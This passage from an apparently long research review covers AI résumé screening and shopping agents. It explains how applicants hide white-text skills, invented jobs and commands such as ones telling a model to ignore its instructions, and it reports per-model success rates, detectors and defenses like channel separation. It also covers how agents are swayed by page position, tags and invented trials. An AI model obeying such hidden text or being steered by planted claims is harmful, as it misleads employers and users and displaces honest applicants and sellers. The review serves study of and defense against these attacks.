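If the preference persists, sellers and applicants who write without a model will lose opportunities to equally good competitors who use one. To avoid this disadvantage, they would have to pay for access to a leading model, a cost that Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". The quality of the model matters too, since GPT-4's product descriptions were chosen 89% of the time and GPT-3.5's 66%. If different models share the preference, applicants would at least not have to guess which model an employer uses.

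Xu and colleagues warn that unequal access to models across income and language groups could widen existing gaps in hiring, and that repeated rounds of screening could entrench one model's style. But a model may also help qualified applicants who write poorly, and some of that help makes their résumés more informative to employers.

The advantage of writing with a model would probably shrink as more people did it. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a related tactic, adding a sentence of empty praise to a résumé, helped less as more applicants used it. If rewriting works the same way, applicants who use a model will eventually gain little over one another, but anyone who doesn't use one will still rank below them.

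## Hidden text in résumés read by AI screeners

When a résumé contains hidden text, the recruiter sees an ordinary résumé, but the screening software may also receive a longer list of skills, a job the applicant never held or a command to rank the applicant first. An applicant who has a model polish a résumé, by contrast, still shows the recruiter the same words that the software receives.

### One file, two readers

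A PDF records each piece of text with its font size, color and position. A viewer uses these to draw the page, so white letters on a white background disappear. Screening software usually starts by extracting the characters, and white letters then look the same as black ones. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026) tested this method with three invented applicants. The résumé of the least qualified, a supermarket cashier, contained commands in white text that only the software would read. Applicants can also hide text by shrinking it to a single point, placing it outside the page or putting it behind another element.

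Hiding text in résumés is older than language models. Employers have long used applicant tracking systems, which store applications and let recruiters search them for keywords, so applicants hid words such as "Microsoft Excel" in their résumés. Text addressed to chatbots became popular in 2025 through TikTok and Reddit, according to *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, found a hidden command only because he had turned all the text in a résumé black. Another applicant hid more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a headshot.

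### How the detectors work

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors to measure hidden text in résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting platform. The one that uses less computing power starts with visual checks for tiny type, text that nearly matches its background, and text that leaves almost no mark when the software draws the page. About 2% of résumés fail at least one of these checks. A language model then reads only the suspicious passages and decides whether each is an attempt to influence screening or a formatting accident.

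The other detector turns each page into an image and separately extracts the text from the file. A model that can read images compares the two and reports any text that a person could not see. Both detectors used GPT-5 in the tests:

| | Visual checks, then model review | Page image compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged résumés that were real cases | 86.1% | 92.7% |
| Average time per résumé | 1.35 seconds | 24.82 seconds |
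| Average cost per résumé | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |

The accuracy figures are estimates from manual review. When both detectors flagged a résumé, reviewers confirmed all 100 cases they sampled. When only the cheaper detector flagged one, they confirmed 60 of 100. That detector's false alarms included decorative text and fragments of watermarks left by file converters. The image-based detector sometimes flagged plainly visible text as hidden, and it often timed out on very long résumés.

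The number of cases that both detectors missed is less certain. The reviewers checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both had passed and found no hidden text, but that result is still compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, both detectors would have missed about 1,800 cases, more than twice the roughly 720 real cases they found in the same test.

General-purpose detectors for prompt injection did much worse. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained confirmed hidden text. PromptGuard caught 5 and PromptArmor caught 7, because both look for commands and most of the hidden text had none. DataSentinel caught 87, but it also flagged nearly every honest résumé. The comparison somewhat favors the new detectors, since the confirmed cases were ones both new detectors had already found.

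### How common hidden text is

For the full count, Zhang and colleagues ran the cheaper detector on 196,682 résumés from two sources:

| | hireEZ's applicant-matching product | Employers' tracking systems |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés | 83,277 | 113,405 |
| Period | July 2024 to November 2025 | July 2019 to December 2025 |
| Flagged for hidden text | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) |
| Share of flagged résumés with data but no commands | 90.5% | 95.7% |

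The 2,030 flagged résumés are about 1% of the total. Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound, but if 86.1% of the flagged résumés were real cases, the confirmed share would be closer to 0.9%. The true rate exceeds 1% only if the detector missed more than about 220 real cases. That is quite possible, but the study doesn't show it.

The hidden data was most often a list of skills. Some applicants hid work experience or a certification, and others copied the employer's requirements word for word. Most of the few who used commands combined several techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions and then praising the candidate. None used the kind of optimized string that researchers have studied in the laboratory.

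In the tracking systems, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 through 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, the share fell from around 1.5% to 1.0%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall. Neither explanation accounts for the cases from 2019, which must have been aimed mainly at keyword searches.

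Duke University's account of the study is more alarming. In *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Kingery (2026) reports that the number of résumés with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. If their share of all résumés fell by a third over the same months, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. Employers had many more cases to deal with, but an individual applicant was less likely to use the tactic.

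The head of data analytics at ManpowerGroup, the largest staffing firm in the United States, told the New York Times that the company detects hidden text in around 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Greenhouse, a hiring platform that handles some 300 million applications a year, estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick.

Different definitions may explain part of the gap. ManpowerGroup's figure counts hidden text of any kind, while hireEZ's excludes text that a model judged to be accidental. But hireEZ's visual checks flagged only about 2% of résumés before that exclusion, so a broader definition alone would probably not produce 10%. ManpowerGroup may also use more sensitive checks, scan a selected group of résumés or attract applicants who use the tactic more often. The article doesn't explain ManpowerGroup's method,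 so it is hard to tell which of these applies. The 1% figure deserves more weight as a general estimate because its method is public and Greenhouse reports the same rate, but some employers could well see far more.

### Why invented qualifications can outlast commands

Many screening systems first parse a résumé, sorting its contents into fields such as skills, employers and degrees, and then compare those fields with the job's requirements. If a job requires experience with Python and an applicant hides the word "Python" in white type, the parser can put it with the visible skills, where it counts toward the score. A hidden command to hire the applicant fits none of these fields, so the parser may discard it before any model reads it.

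Other systems search the résumés before scoring them. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) describes such a process, which it bases on interviews with companies that use language models for hiring. An embedding model, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, selects the résumés closest to the job posting, and a language model then summarizes them for the recruiter. Hidden text copied from the posting could help a résumé get selected. A hidden command probably wouldn't, because it has little in common with the posting.

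Zhang and colleagues suggest that parsing is a likely reason applicants prefer data to commands, but they deliberately did not test whether hidden text changed hiring outcomes. The preference could also be a habit left over from keyword filters.

Invented qualifications can work even when a model reads the whole résumé. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, took 150 pairs of real job postings and LinkedIn profiles and asked models to rate each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They then added hidden text and counted how often the rating rose. The table shows some of the results, before and after they told the model to reject anyone who was trying to cheat:

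| Model | Hidden keywords | Hidden command | Invented job | Command, after warning | Invented job, after warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.4% | 82.6% | 99.6% | 8.4% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 93.7% | 92.3% | 97.1% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 9.1% | 20.6% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.6% | 12.6% | 40.0% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
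| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.3% | 8.1% | 19.2% | 4.2% | 6.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.5% | 39.0% | 28.9% | 24.9% | 13.7% |

Hiding an invented job in a résumé worked more often than hiding a command in 10 of the 12 model settings tested. Hidden keywords were usually the least effective, although real applicants hide lists of skills more than anything else. This suggests applicants are either writing for keyword filters or using a weak method. Hidden text almost always worked on GPT-5 Mini when the model used minimal reasoning, but much less often when it reasoned more.

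With GPT-5, the warning stopped most commands but few invented jobs, as one would expect if the model treats the job as evidence. Several other models rejected the invented job when given the warning. The text they read still included the web code that concealed the job and labels describing it as hidden, which may have helped them. Text extracted from a PDF would usually lack those clues. The invented entry also called the candidate a perfect match, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the false facts.

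The warning also hurt honest applicants. In one test, it reduced the share of unaltered résumés rated as a match from 46.2% to 33.7%.

### One applicant or several

To test what happens when applicants compete, Baxi and colleagues asked a model to rank ten invented résumés for an IT support job. Some contained a sentence describing the candidate as exceptionally well qualified. Others contained a command to rate the candidate above everyone else regardless of the résumé. The praise added no facts, so it tested the effect of empty claims rather than of hidden skills like those found at hireEZ.

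The table shows the average number of places an applicant gained when nobody else used the tactic. In the mixed group, five applicants had ten years of experience and five had only the required five years.

| Applicant using the tactic | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, command | GPT-4o mini, praise | GPT-4o mini, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten with equal experience | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
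| Ten years of experience, mixed group | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Five years of experience, mixed group | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

With DeepSeek, praise worked as well as a command when the candidates were otherwise equal. A difference in experience weakened the effect of praise but didn't remove it, and some applicants with five years of experience moved ahead of others with ten. The more experienced applicants gained less, partly because they started nearer the top.

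Baxi and colleagues then added the same text to more of the résumés. Among applicants with equal experience, the gains with DeepSeek shrank steadily and nearly disappeared once about eight of the ten résumés contained it. At the rates hireEZ measured, few applicants would face a rival using the same trick, so an applicant who tries it today is closer to the case in the table.

Reports from real job hunts are less informative. One graduate told the New York Times that she got one interview from about 60 applications with her normal résumé, and six from about 30 after she added hidden commands. She may have applied for different jobs or at a better time, and applicants who tried the trick without success have less reason to tell a reporter.

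### Separating the résumé from the instructions

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) proposes a defense called channel separation, which does not depend on recognizing every command. The software places the applicant's text between markers and tells the model to treat everything between them as material to evaluate, never as instructions to follow. It also deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé so that an applicant cannot end the protected section early. Before channel separation, three filters remove text that a reader would not see, clean up disguised characters and delete phrases that look like commands.

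Barach tested the system on 104 synthetic documents, 72 of which contained commands. Without a defense, all 72 attacks succeeded. The three filters together still let 16.7% through, because some commands used wording that the filters did not recognize. Channel separation alone blocked all 72.

That zero follows from the test's design. The screener was a simple program rather than a language model, and Barach had programmed it to ignore commands between the markers. He acknowledges that a real model may not ignore them. The experiment shows how filters fail when an attacker rephrases a command, but it can't show how well separation works in practice.

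Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested separation on four models. Three of the four frequently followed commands embedded in an unmarked résumé. They then added a warning and marked the résumé's text, for example by replacing its spaces with a special character. They report that separation can reduce how often models follow the commands from about 96% to below 6%, but the results varied by model. GPT-OSS-120B followed no commands after a warning alone, while Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed them even when the text was marked.

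Separating instructions from data doesn't protect against an invented job, because the model is supposed to treat the résumé as evidence. ResumeShield's filter for invisible text would remove a job written in hidden text, but the current version doesn't handle PDFs, the format in which hireEZ found its cases of hidden text.

### The same claim in visible type

Both hireEZ detectors look for differences between what a person sees and what the software reads, so they have nothing to flag when an applicant lists a false skill in visible text. Barach excludes visible false claims from his system's scope and calls them a problem of truthfulness rather than injection.

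He also argues that attackers face a dilemma, because detectors can find a hidden command and recruiters can see a visible one. This is convincing for commands, which look absurd on a résumé. But a false skill in a visible list looks like any other skill, so an applicant who fears the detector can stop hiding it. An interviewer may still ask about the skill, but to catch the lie earlier, an employer would have to test the skill, contact a former employer or check the certificate.

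Hidden text can also be true. An applicant might hide another name for a skill that the visible résumé already lists, in case the software searches for that name. The hireEZ researchers did not try to verify applicants' qualifications, so nobody knows how many of the hidden skills were false. Kingery adds that some applicants may have unknowingly used templates that contained hidden text.

Natalie Park, a recruiter at the software company Commercetools, told the New York Times that she rejects applicants when she finds hidden text. A recruiter who has seen the text can at least judge it. If an employer automatically rejected every résumé flagged by the cheaper detector, about 14 in 100 of those rejections would be wrong, based on the manual review. Barach therefore recommends sending flagged résumés to a person.

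### The applicants' case

Some applicants see nothing wrong with hidden text. Fame Razak, a technology consultant who added hidden praise to his résumé, pointed out that recruiters use AI to screen applicants: "If it's OK for them, then surely it's OK for me." Tom Oliver, the applicant whose command Taylor found, argued that, without human review, an applicant just needs a first chance.

The argument has some force because applicants rarely know which system reads their résumés or what it rewards. Mu and colleagues found that three models gave the same rating to only 20.7% of 463 pairs of jobs and candidates, with no hidden text involved. One model accepted 80.3% of the candidates and another accepted 19.9%. An honest applicant's chances could therefore depend heavily on which model the employer had bought, and screeners may also favor résumés written by a model. (People were not consistent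 either. Three reviewers with hiring experience agreed on whether the candidate was a match in only 41% of 61 cases.)

But the tactic mostly harms other applicants, who face the same opaque system. In Baxi and colleagues' rankings, every place one applicant gained was lost by another. Opacity is a good reason to demand that employers explain their criteria or let a person review rejections. It is a weaker reason to invent a job, although listing a real skill in hidden text for a crude keyword filter is easier to defend.

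Employers can also reduce the reward for strategic writing. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studies hiring when applicants have unequal access to language models. The researchers treat this as strategic classification, in which people change what they submit because they know a system will judge it. In their "two-ticket" scheme, the employer has a language model rewrite each résumé and considers both versions, which gives applicants who could not afford a good model some of the same help. The researchers tested the scheme on real résumés with an open-source screening tool. It handles differences in writing better than false facts, since a rewritten résumé would normally still include an invented job.

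## Measuring susceptibility when no choice is objectively correct

A tester can mark an agent wrong for naming the wrong Best Picture winner, but ten sensible shoppers asked to "buy a good mousepad" could choose ten different ones. An attack success rate, the share of runs in which the agent picks the attacker's option, is therefore hard to interpret, because the agent might have picked that option without the attack. In the Bing test by Nestaas and colleagues, for example, the invented cameras received many recommendations even with plain listings, so the attack accounts only for the increase over that baseline.

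The choice shift isolates that increase:

choice shift = P(agent picks the product | content under test) − P(agent picks the product | neutral content)

The tester randomly assigns runs to the two conditions and either holds everything else fixed or randomizes it too. Martinez defines the effect of any edit as the average difference in some metric with and without the edit. For a choice shift, the metric is 1 if the agent picks the product and 0 if it doesn't. A seller who edits a live page and compares this week's answers with last week's mixes the effect of the edit with the engine's random variation.

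Susceptibility is the size of the shifts in an agent's choices caused by content that should not matter to the user's goal. Measuring it requires judging whether the content should have affected the choice, because the shift itself only shows how large the effect was.

### Choices where one option is plainly better

Researchers can avoid this problem by building a choice that has a right answer. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues did this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) with ACES, a mock online shop. The agent sees a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and puts one in the cart. In one set of tests, the eight listings are identical except that one is slightly cheaper or has a slightly higher rating. Choosing any other listing counts as a failure, so an agent that picked at random would fail 87.5% of the time.

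| Model | Failed to pick the item 1% cheaper | Failed to pick the item 10% cheaper | Failed to pick the item rated 0.1 stars higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

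Newer models mostly did better, although Claude Sonnet 4 missed the higher rating more often than its predecessor. When Allouah and colleagues read the models' explanations, they found that some models had not noticed the difference. Others noticed it but chose a worse listing without giving a reason, or dismissed the low price as a display error.

These tests check for basic competence. They reveal little about persuasion, because a seller's claim about a laboratory trial doesn't make one mousepad better than another in every respect. An agent could pass all of these tests and still believe a seller who invented a trial.

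### Counterbalanced pairs

When neither product is plainly better, the tester can set up a known baseline. Suppose 80% of agents prefer one brand of tomatoes to another. The tester attaches a label to the popular brand for half the agents and to the unpopular brand for the other half. If the label has no effect, 80% of the first group and 20% of the second will choose the labeled brand, an average of 50%. Any systematic departure from 50% comes from the label, regardless of which brand the agents prefer.

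*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to agents that operate a web browser. A nudge is a change in how a shop presents its options that steers the choice without removing any of them. The paper adapts a grocery-shopping experiment that Ingendahl and colleagues ran on people. Each agent bought one of two products in each of six categories, such as tomatoes and pasta, for a meal with friends. A third of the agents saw a neutral shop. Another third saw a shop with one product in each category already selected, which is called a default. The rest saw one product in each category labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction.

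The study draws on dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, reflective kind. A default works on automatic thinking because keeping it takes no effort, while a satisfaction label works only if the shopper reads and weighs it. Halimeh and colleagues used the models' reasoning setting as a rough stand-in for the two kinds of thinking, turning reasoning off for half the agents and setting it to high for the rest. In all, 3,600 agents running on six models made 21,600 choices:

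| Shop | Chose the target product, reasoning off | Chose the target product, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | About 50% | About 50% |
| Target selected in advance | 92% | 86% |
| Target labeled highest in satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

More reasoning therefore reduced the default's effect on choices from about 42 points to 36 and increased the label's effect from about 46 points to 48. The label's increase is small in points because the agents were already close to the maximum, but it is 71% when measured in odds.

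Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default in 84% of choices without reasoning and 48% with it, so reasoning removed the whole effect. GPT-5.4-mini followed the label in 91% of choices without reasoning and 99% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the label every time at both settings, so this test couldn't detect any effect of reasoning on it. Attaching the label to a clearly worse product would have made an effect easier to detect.

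In the test by Bi and colleagues, by contrast, reasoning made agents less likely to recommend invented brands. Those agents could search for more evidence, while the grocery agents had little besides a picture, a short description and the label. Reasoning may help mainly when agents can find more evidence, but neither study tested that.

### Randomized listings

A pair tests one cue at a time. To compare cues with price and ratings, Allouah and colleagues took real Amazon listings in eight categories, including mousepads, toothpaste and washing machines, and generated 500 random scenarios for each category. In every scenario they shuffled the eight products and changed their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also attached the tags "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X Remaining" at random, so a tag's effect could not be due to better products being more likely to receive it.

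They analyzed the choices with a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for choices among several options. The model gives each product j in scenario i a utility, which is a score for how attractive the agent finds it:

U_ij = position_ij + tags_ij + β_price × ln(price_ij) + β_rating × rating_ij + β_reviews × ln(reviews_ij) + θ_j + ε_ij

The position term adds a coefficient for the product's row and another for its column, and the tag term adds one for each tag present. θ_j covers whatever stays the same about the product across scenarios, such as its brand and title, and ε_ij is random. If V_ij is the utility without the random part, the chance that the agent picks product j is:

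P(j) = e^(V_ij) ÷ Σ e^(V_ik)

where the sum runs over all eight products on the page.

For Claude Sonnet 4, the top-row coefficient was 1.224. Since e^1.224 is about 3.40, the odds of its choosing a top-row product over an identical one in the bottom row are 3.4 to 1. If all eight products were identical and the columns didn't matter, the four top products would have a weight of 3.40 each and the four bottom products a weight of 1 each, for a total of 17.6. Each top product would get 3.40 ÷ 17.6, or 19.3%, of the choices, and each bottom product would get 1 ÷ 17.6, or 5.7%. An agent that ignored the rows would choose each product 12.5% of the time.

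The column a product appeared in affected how often each model chose it. Claude chose products in the two middle columns more often, GPT-4.1 those in the first, and Gemini 2.5 Flash those in the last two. The coefficients imply that GPT-4.1 would choose the product in the top left corner about 37% of the time if all the products were identical. The models still chose products in certain positions more often when the researchers gave them a plain ranked list of product data instead of a web page.

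For a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, the "Overall Pick" tag raised the chance to 24.3% with Claude, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini. The "Sponsored" tag lowered it to between 7.9% and 8.9%. The scarcity tag had no significant effect on Claude or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini less likely to choose the product. Scarcity copy in the skincare trials also did little to help the products that carried it.

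ACES leaves out much of real shopping, such as opening product pages. The three models date from 2025 and ran without reasoning. The formula also assumes that the ratio between two products' chances of being chosen does not depend on the other listings, which may not hold when several listings make the same claim.

### What a rewritten title can gain

Sellers can't freely word the tags and prices in ACES, so Allouah and colleagues tested wording separately. In each category, they picked one product at random from those the shopping agent had bought at least once. They gave GPT-4.1, acting for the seller, a screenshot of the shop, the product's features and the sales of all eight products, and asked it to suggest a better title without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. They then ran 200 trials with the old title and 200 with the new one, using the same sequence of shuffled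 positions for both.

The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The figure for Claude is about twice its standard error of 1.3 points, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. For example, one desk pad's new title included the word "large" and had "non-slip" and "waterproof" closer to the front. The pad's share rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 and 5.3 with Claude, but the gain of 2.0 with Gemini was not significant.

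In 18 of the 24 combinations of category and model, the new title made no statistically significant difference. Some of these titles may still have raised the product's share by too little to detect. With 200 trials for each title, and treating the runs as independent, a product that starts with a 20% share has to gain about eight percentage points for the change to be statistically significant.

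### Converting a shift into price or rating

A coefficient of 1.224 means little to a shop owner. The same model can express it as a price, by asking how much more a seller could charge in the top row and be just as likely to make the sale. The answer is to multiply the price by:

λ = e^(−β ÷ β_price)

Claude's price coefficient was −1.623, so the top row allows a seller to multiply the price by e^(1.224 ÷ 1.623), or about 2.13. The table shows the equivalent price changes for each model:

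| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| Gain an "Overall Pick" tag | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Gain 0.1 rating stars | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Double the number of reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| Gain a "Sponsored" tag | −8% | −14% | −11% |

The largest figures go beyond most of the data. The experiment varied prices around their original values, and under the distribution it used, only about one price in a hundred would have more than doubled. A claim that Claude would accept a doubled price for a top-row mousepad is therefore mostly an extrapolation.

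Chu and Hou made a similar conversion for marketing language. Their Bias Surplus Value is the real improvement that would give a product the same win rate as the language does. With authority copy that cited an invented clinical trial, an unknown brand won 73.3% of trials. In a separate experiment without the copy, the unknown brand won 64.3% with a rating advantage of about 0.1 stars and 76.7% with about 0.2. Linear interpolation between those two results gives the copy a value of 0.17 stars. By the same method, the copy was worth a 15.3% discount or 1.92 times as many reviews. Social proof was worth 0.08 stars, and none of the three kinds of sales pressure was worth more than about 0.01.

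This measure is easy to understand, but the figure of 0.17 looks more precise than it is. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the copy's win rate corresponds to about 0.09 stars, while the upper end has no equivalent in stars because even the largest rating advantage tested won only about 75% of the time. For Claude's results alone, no conversion is possible, because the copy with the invented trial won more often than any rating advantage did.

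The exchange rates also depend on the test. In the skincare experiment, 0.17 stars had the same effect as a 15.3% discount. In ACES, a gain of 0.1 stars offset a 35% price increase with Claude. A sentence's value in stars therefore makes sense only alongside the products, prices and models tested.

### People and stated preferences as reference points

Another option is to compare agents with people shown the same cues. Cherep and colleagues did this with ABxLab, where added lines of text shifted the choices of 30 people by 9.9 points and those of some models by about three times as much. The comparison shows how choices change when a person hands the shopping to an agent, but not whether the person or the agent chose better.

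Ratings illustrate the difficulty. In ordinary pairs, a higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 5 percentage points among the human participants, which was not statistically significant, and by 30 to 80 points with most models. The agents may have used the evidence better than the people did, but Cherep and colleagues cite research in which customer ratings often matched more objective measures of quality poorly, so relying on ratings almost entirely is also hard to defend.

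ACES had no human participants. Allouah and colleagues note that the models' price sensitivity was broadly similar to published estimates for human shoppers, with a 1% price increase reducing a small product's sales by about 1.6% to 2.2%. But the models differed so much from one another in other respects that most of them must also differ from people.

A stated preference gives a firmer standard for judging an agent's choices. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to prioritize price, a 10% price cut raised the odds that Claude would choose a product by 81%, compared with about 20% under the ordinary prompt. The same instruction sharply reduced the advantage of the "Overall Pick" tag. In ABxLab, the effect of the added lines nearly disappeared when the agent was told that the user distrusted experts.

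Position effects were harder to reduce. When the researchers told the agents not to let a product's place on the page influence them, the effects did not change significantly for Claude or GPT-4.1, while Gemini's preference for the top row fell by about a third. An agent that is still influenced by a cue after the user has told it not to be is making a mistake by the user's own standard, and this is probably the clearest error in the experiments.

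### Which sensitivities are errors?

Most requests don't come with such instructions, which makes an agent's response to an endorsement harder to judge. An endorsement is evidence only to the extent that good products carry it more often than poor ones. If 30% of good cameras and 10% of poor cameras have an expert's recommendation, seeing one triples the odds that a camera is good. If any seller can add a recommendation for free, good and poor cameras may carry one equally often, in which case seeing one shouldn't change the odds.

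In ACES, the "Overall Pick" tag carried no information because the researchers assigned it at random, but the agents had no way of knowing that. On a real platform, the tag might well reflect sales, returns or reviews, and a shopper who disregarded it would be ignoring useful information. The experiment precisely measures how strongly the agents respond to the tag, but it can't show that they respond too strongly.

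The same doubt applies to the satisfaction labels in the grocery shop. Halimeh and colleagues classify them as social influence and conclude that reasoning does not make agents more robust. But a careful shopper would want to know about customer satisfaction when two packets of pasta differ in little else. The agents that reasoned more and followed the label more may have been making better use of the available information. Keeping a default is also a harmless way to choose between two products that suit the user equally well.

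Researchers could define an error by the user's goals, by the truth of the content or by consistency. These standards disagree about many of the cases:

| What moved the agent | By the user's goals | By truth | By consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product's place on the page | An error, unless the order reflects suitability | Nothing to check | An error |
| An invented clinical trial | An error if it leads to a worse product | An error | Not an error if the agent treats all trials alike |
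| A genuine expert endorsement | An error only if the user distrusts experts | Not an error | Not an error |
| A reworded title with the same facts | An error if it leads to a worse fit | Not an error | An error |
| A free second item | Not an error if the user can use two | Not an error | Not an error |

The user's goals matter most, since the agent is supposed to work for the user. A shift in choice between two identical creams doesn't harm the user, although the rival seller loses a sale. Harm begins when the cue outweighs something the user cares about, so the price conversions are closer to a measure of harm than the shifts are. But applying this standard requires knowing what the user wants, and the usual test prompt describes a user with no particular requirements.

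The natural standard for judging a seller is whether its claims are true. Chu and Hou distinguish real certifications and trials, vague phrases such as "clinically proven", and made-up studies, and they describe only the last as potential false advertising. Truth is a less fair standard for judging an agent that sees only the listing, but it becomes fairer once the agent can search. A tester could offer two similar creams, one citing a published trial and the other an invented one, and let the agent look them up. An agent with good judgment would respond more to the real trial. Chu and Hou could not make this comparison because their experiments used invented trials and no search tool.

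An agent is consistent if its choice stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. A tester can check this without knowing the truth or the user's wishes, by shuffling the products or rewording a title without altering its facts. Consistency is also the measure least connected to good choices, because an agent that believed every clinical trial, real or invented, would be perfectly consistent. Some changes that seem irrelevant also carry information. If a shop sorts products by suitability, an agent has a reason to start at the top, unless the user has told it to disregard the order.

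A sensible procedure would check consistency first, because errors are easiest to establish there, and use truth and stated preferences for claims that consistency can't settle. It should also consider how the agent's behavior affects sellers. Discounting content with a "Sponsored" tag is reasonable, but a seller who discloses an advertisement then loses sales, while one who puts the same praise in an ordinary-looking review avoids that loss.

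### Repeated runs and model updates

All of these measurements depend on the tester being able to tell a shift in choice from ordinary variation, which is considerable in live search engines. For *Don't Measure Once* (2026), Schulte and colleagues asked four engines the same questions every day for about six weeks in early 2026. They compared the sources cited on consecutive days using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sources on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was between 0.34 and 0.42. For two lists of ten sources, 0.35 means that about five appear on both. The brands in the answers also changed, with an average index of 0.45 for sporting goods, the least stable category.

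According to Martinez, answers varied about as much within 24 hours as from one day to the next, so much of the variation comes from randomness in the engine rather than from news or changes to the web. Setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, to zero does not remove the variation, because the search index and the retrieved pages can still change.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) estimated how much each website's share of citations would vary by chance. Sielinski repeated questions about three consumer product topics on Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Gemini, daily and every ten minutes. Many of the apparent differences between websites were too small to distinguish from chance variation. A company that checks its visibility once and finds itself ahead of a competitor may therefore be ahead only by chance.

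Schulte and colleagues suggest seven or eight runs per question as a starting point. Martinez cautions that this number comes from a small set of Swiss queries and at most ten repetitions, and recommends continuing until the margin of error is small enough for the purpose. Detecting a shift in choices can take many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, the usual standard, a study needs about 50 runs in each condition for a shift from 20% to 45%, and about 1,100 for a shift from 20% to 25%.

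Running one question more times doesn't replace testing more questions. *Ask Again* (2026) warns that a change in a single question's answers after an edit can be ordinary variation, so a test needs many questions, each measured before and after. The engines could return different lists of products even when two runs used the same sources and search query. Chu and Hou had a related problem with repeated calls to the same models, so they calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole groups of trials that shared a model, product type and language.

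An update to the model can change the results more abruptly. Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release after Allouah and colleagues had begun their tests. The preview version had slightly favored the bottom row, but the official release favored the top. With the same listings, one Fitbit watch's share fell by 25.1 percentage points and the most popular office lamp and toilet paper changed, so a seller who had tuned a title to the preview version would have had to tune it again.

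A model's behavior can also change without a new release. Between early August and late September 2025, the estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 stayed about the same, but Gemini's preference for the top row grew significantly. Halimeh and colleagues warn that providers may change a model while keeping its name, so a susceptibility score needs a date as well as a model name. Testers can keep such changes from skewing a comparison by alternating between the two conditions instead of finishing one before starting the other.

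## What happens when every seller optimizes

When a seller gets AI agents to recommend its camera more often, it takes most of the extra sales from other sellers. Those sellers now sell less even though they changed nothing, and the obvious way to win the sales back is to copy the tactic.

Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this pressure on web pages in *Beyond the Vacuum*. For queries from the original GEO benchmark, each with five pages, they rewrote zero to four of a target page's competitors. An unedited target page had a position-adjusted score of 20.0, an even share among five pages, when no competitors had been rewritten. Averaged over all levels of competition, its score fell to 18.0. A publisher may therefore have to optimize just to keep its visibility.

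### A payoff table for two sellers

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by taking some action, whatever the others do, but all are worse off if everyone takes it than if nobody does. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, uses it to model two sellers of interchangeable products. If neither manipulates the search engine, they split the market evenly. If only one seller's manipulation succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, they split a market that has shrunk because the answers are worse and users trust them less.

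Suppose the market is worth 100 sales a month. Manipulation succeeds 60% of the time and costs each seller the equivalent of 5 sales, and half the market disappears in any month when both succeed. The table gives each seller's expected result after costs, with seller A's first:

| | Seller B writes plainly | Seller B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller A writes plainly** | 50, 50 | 20, 75 |
| **Seller A manipulates** | 75, 20 | 36, 36 |

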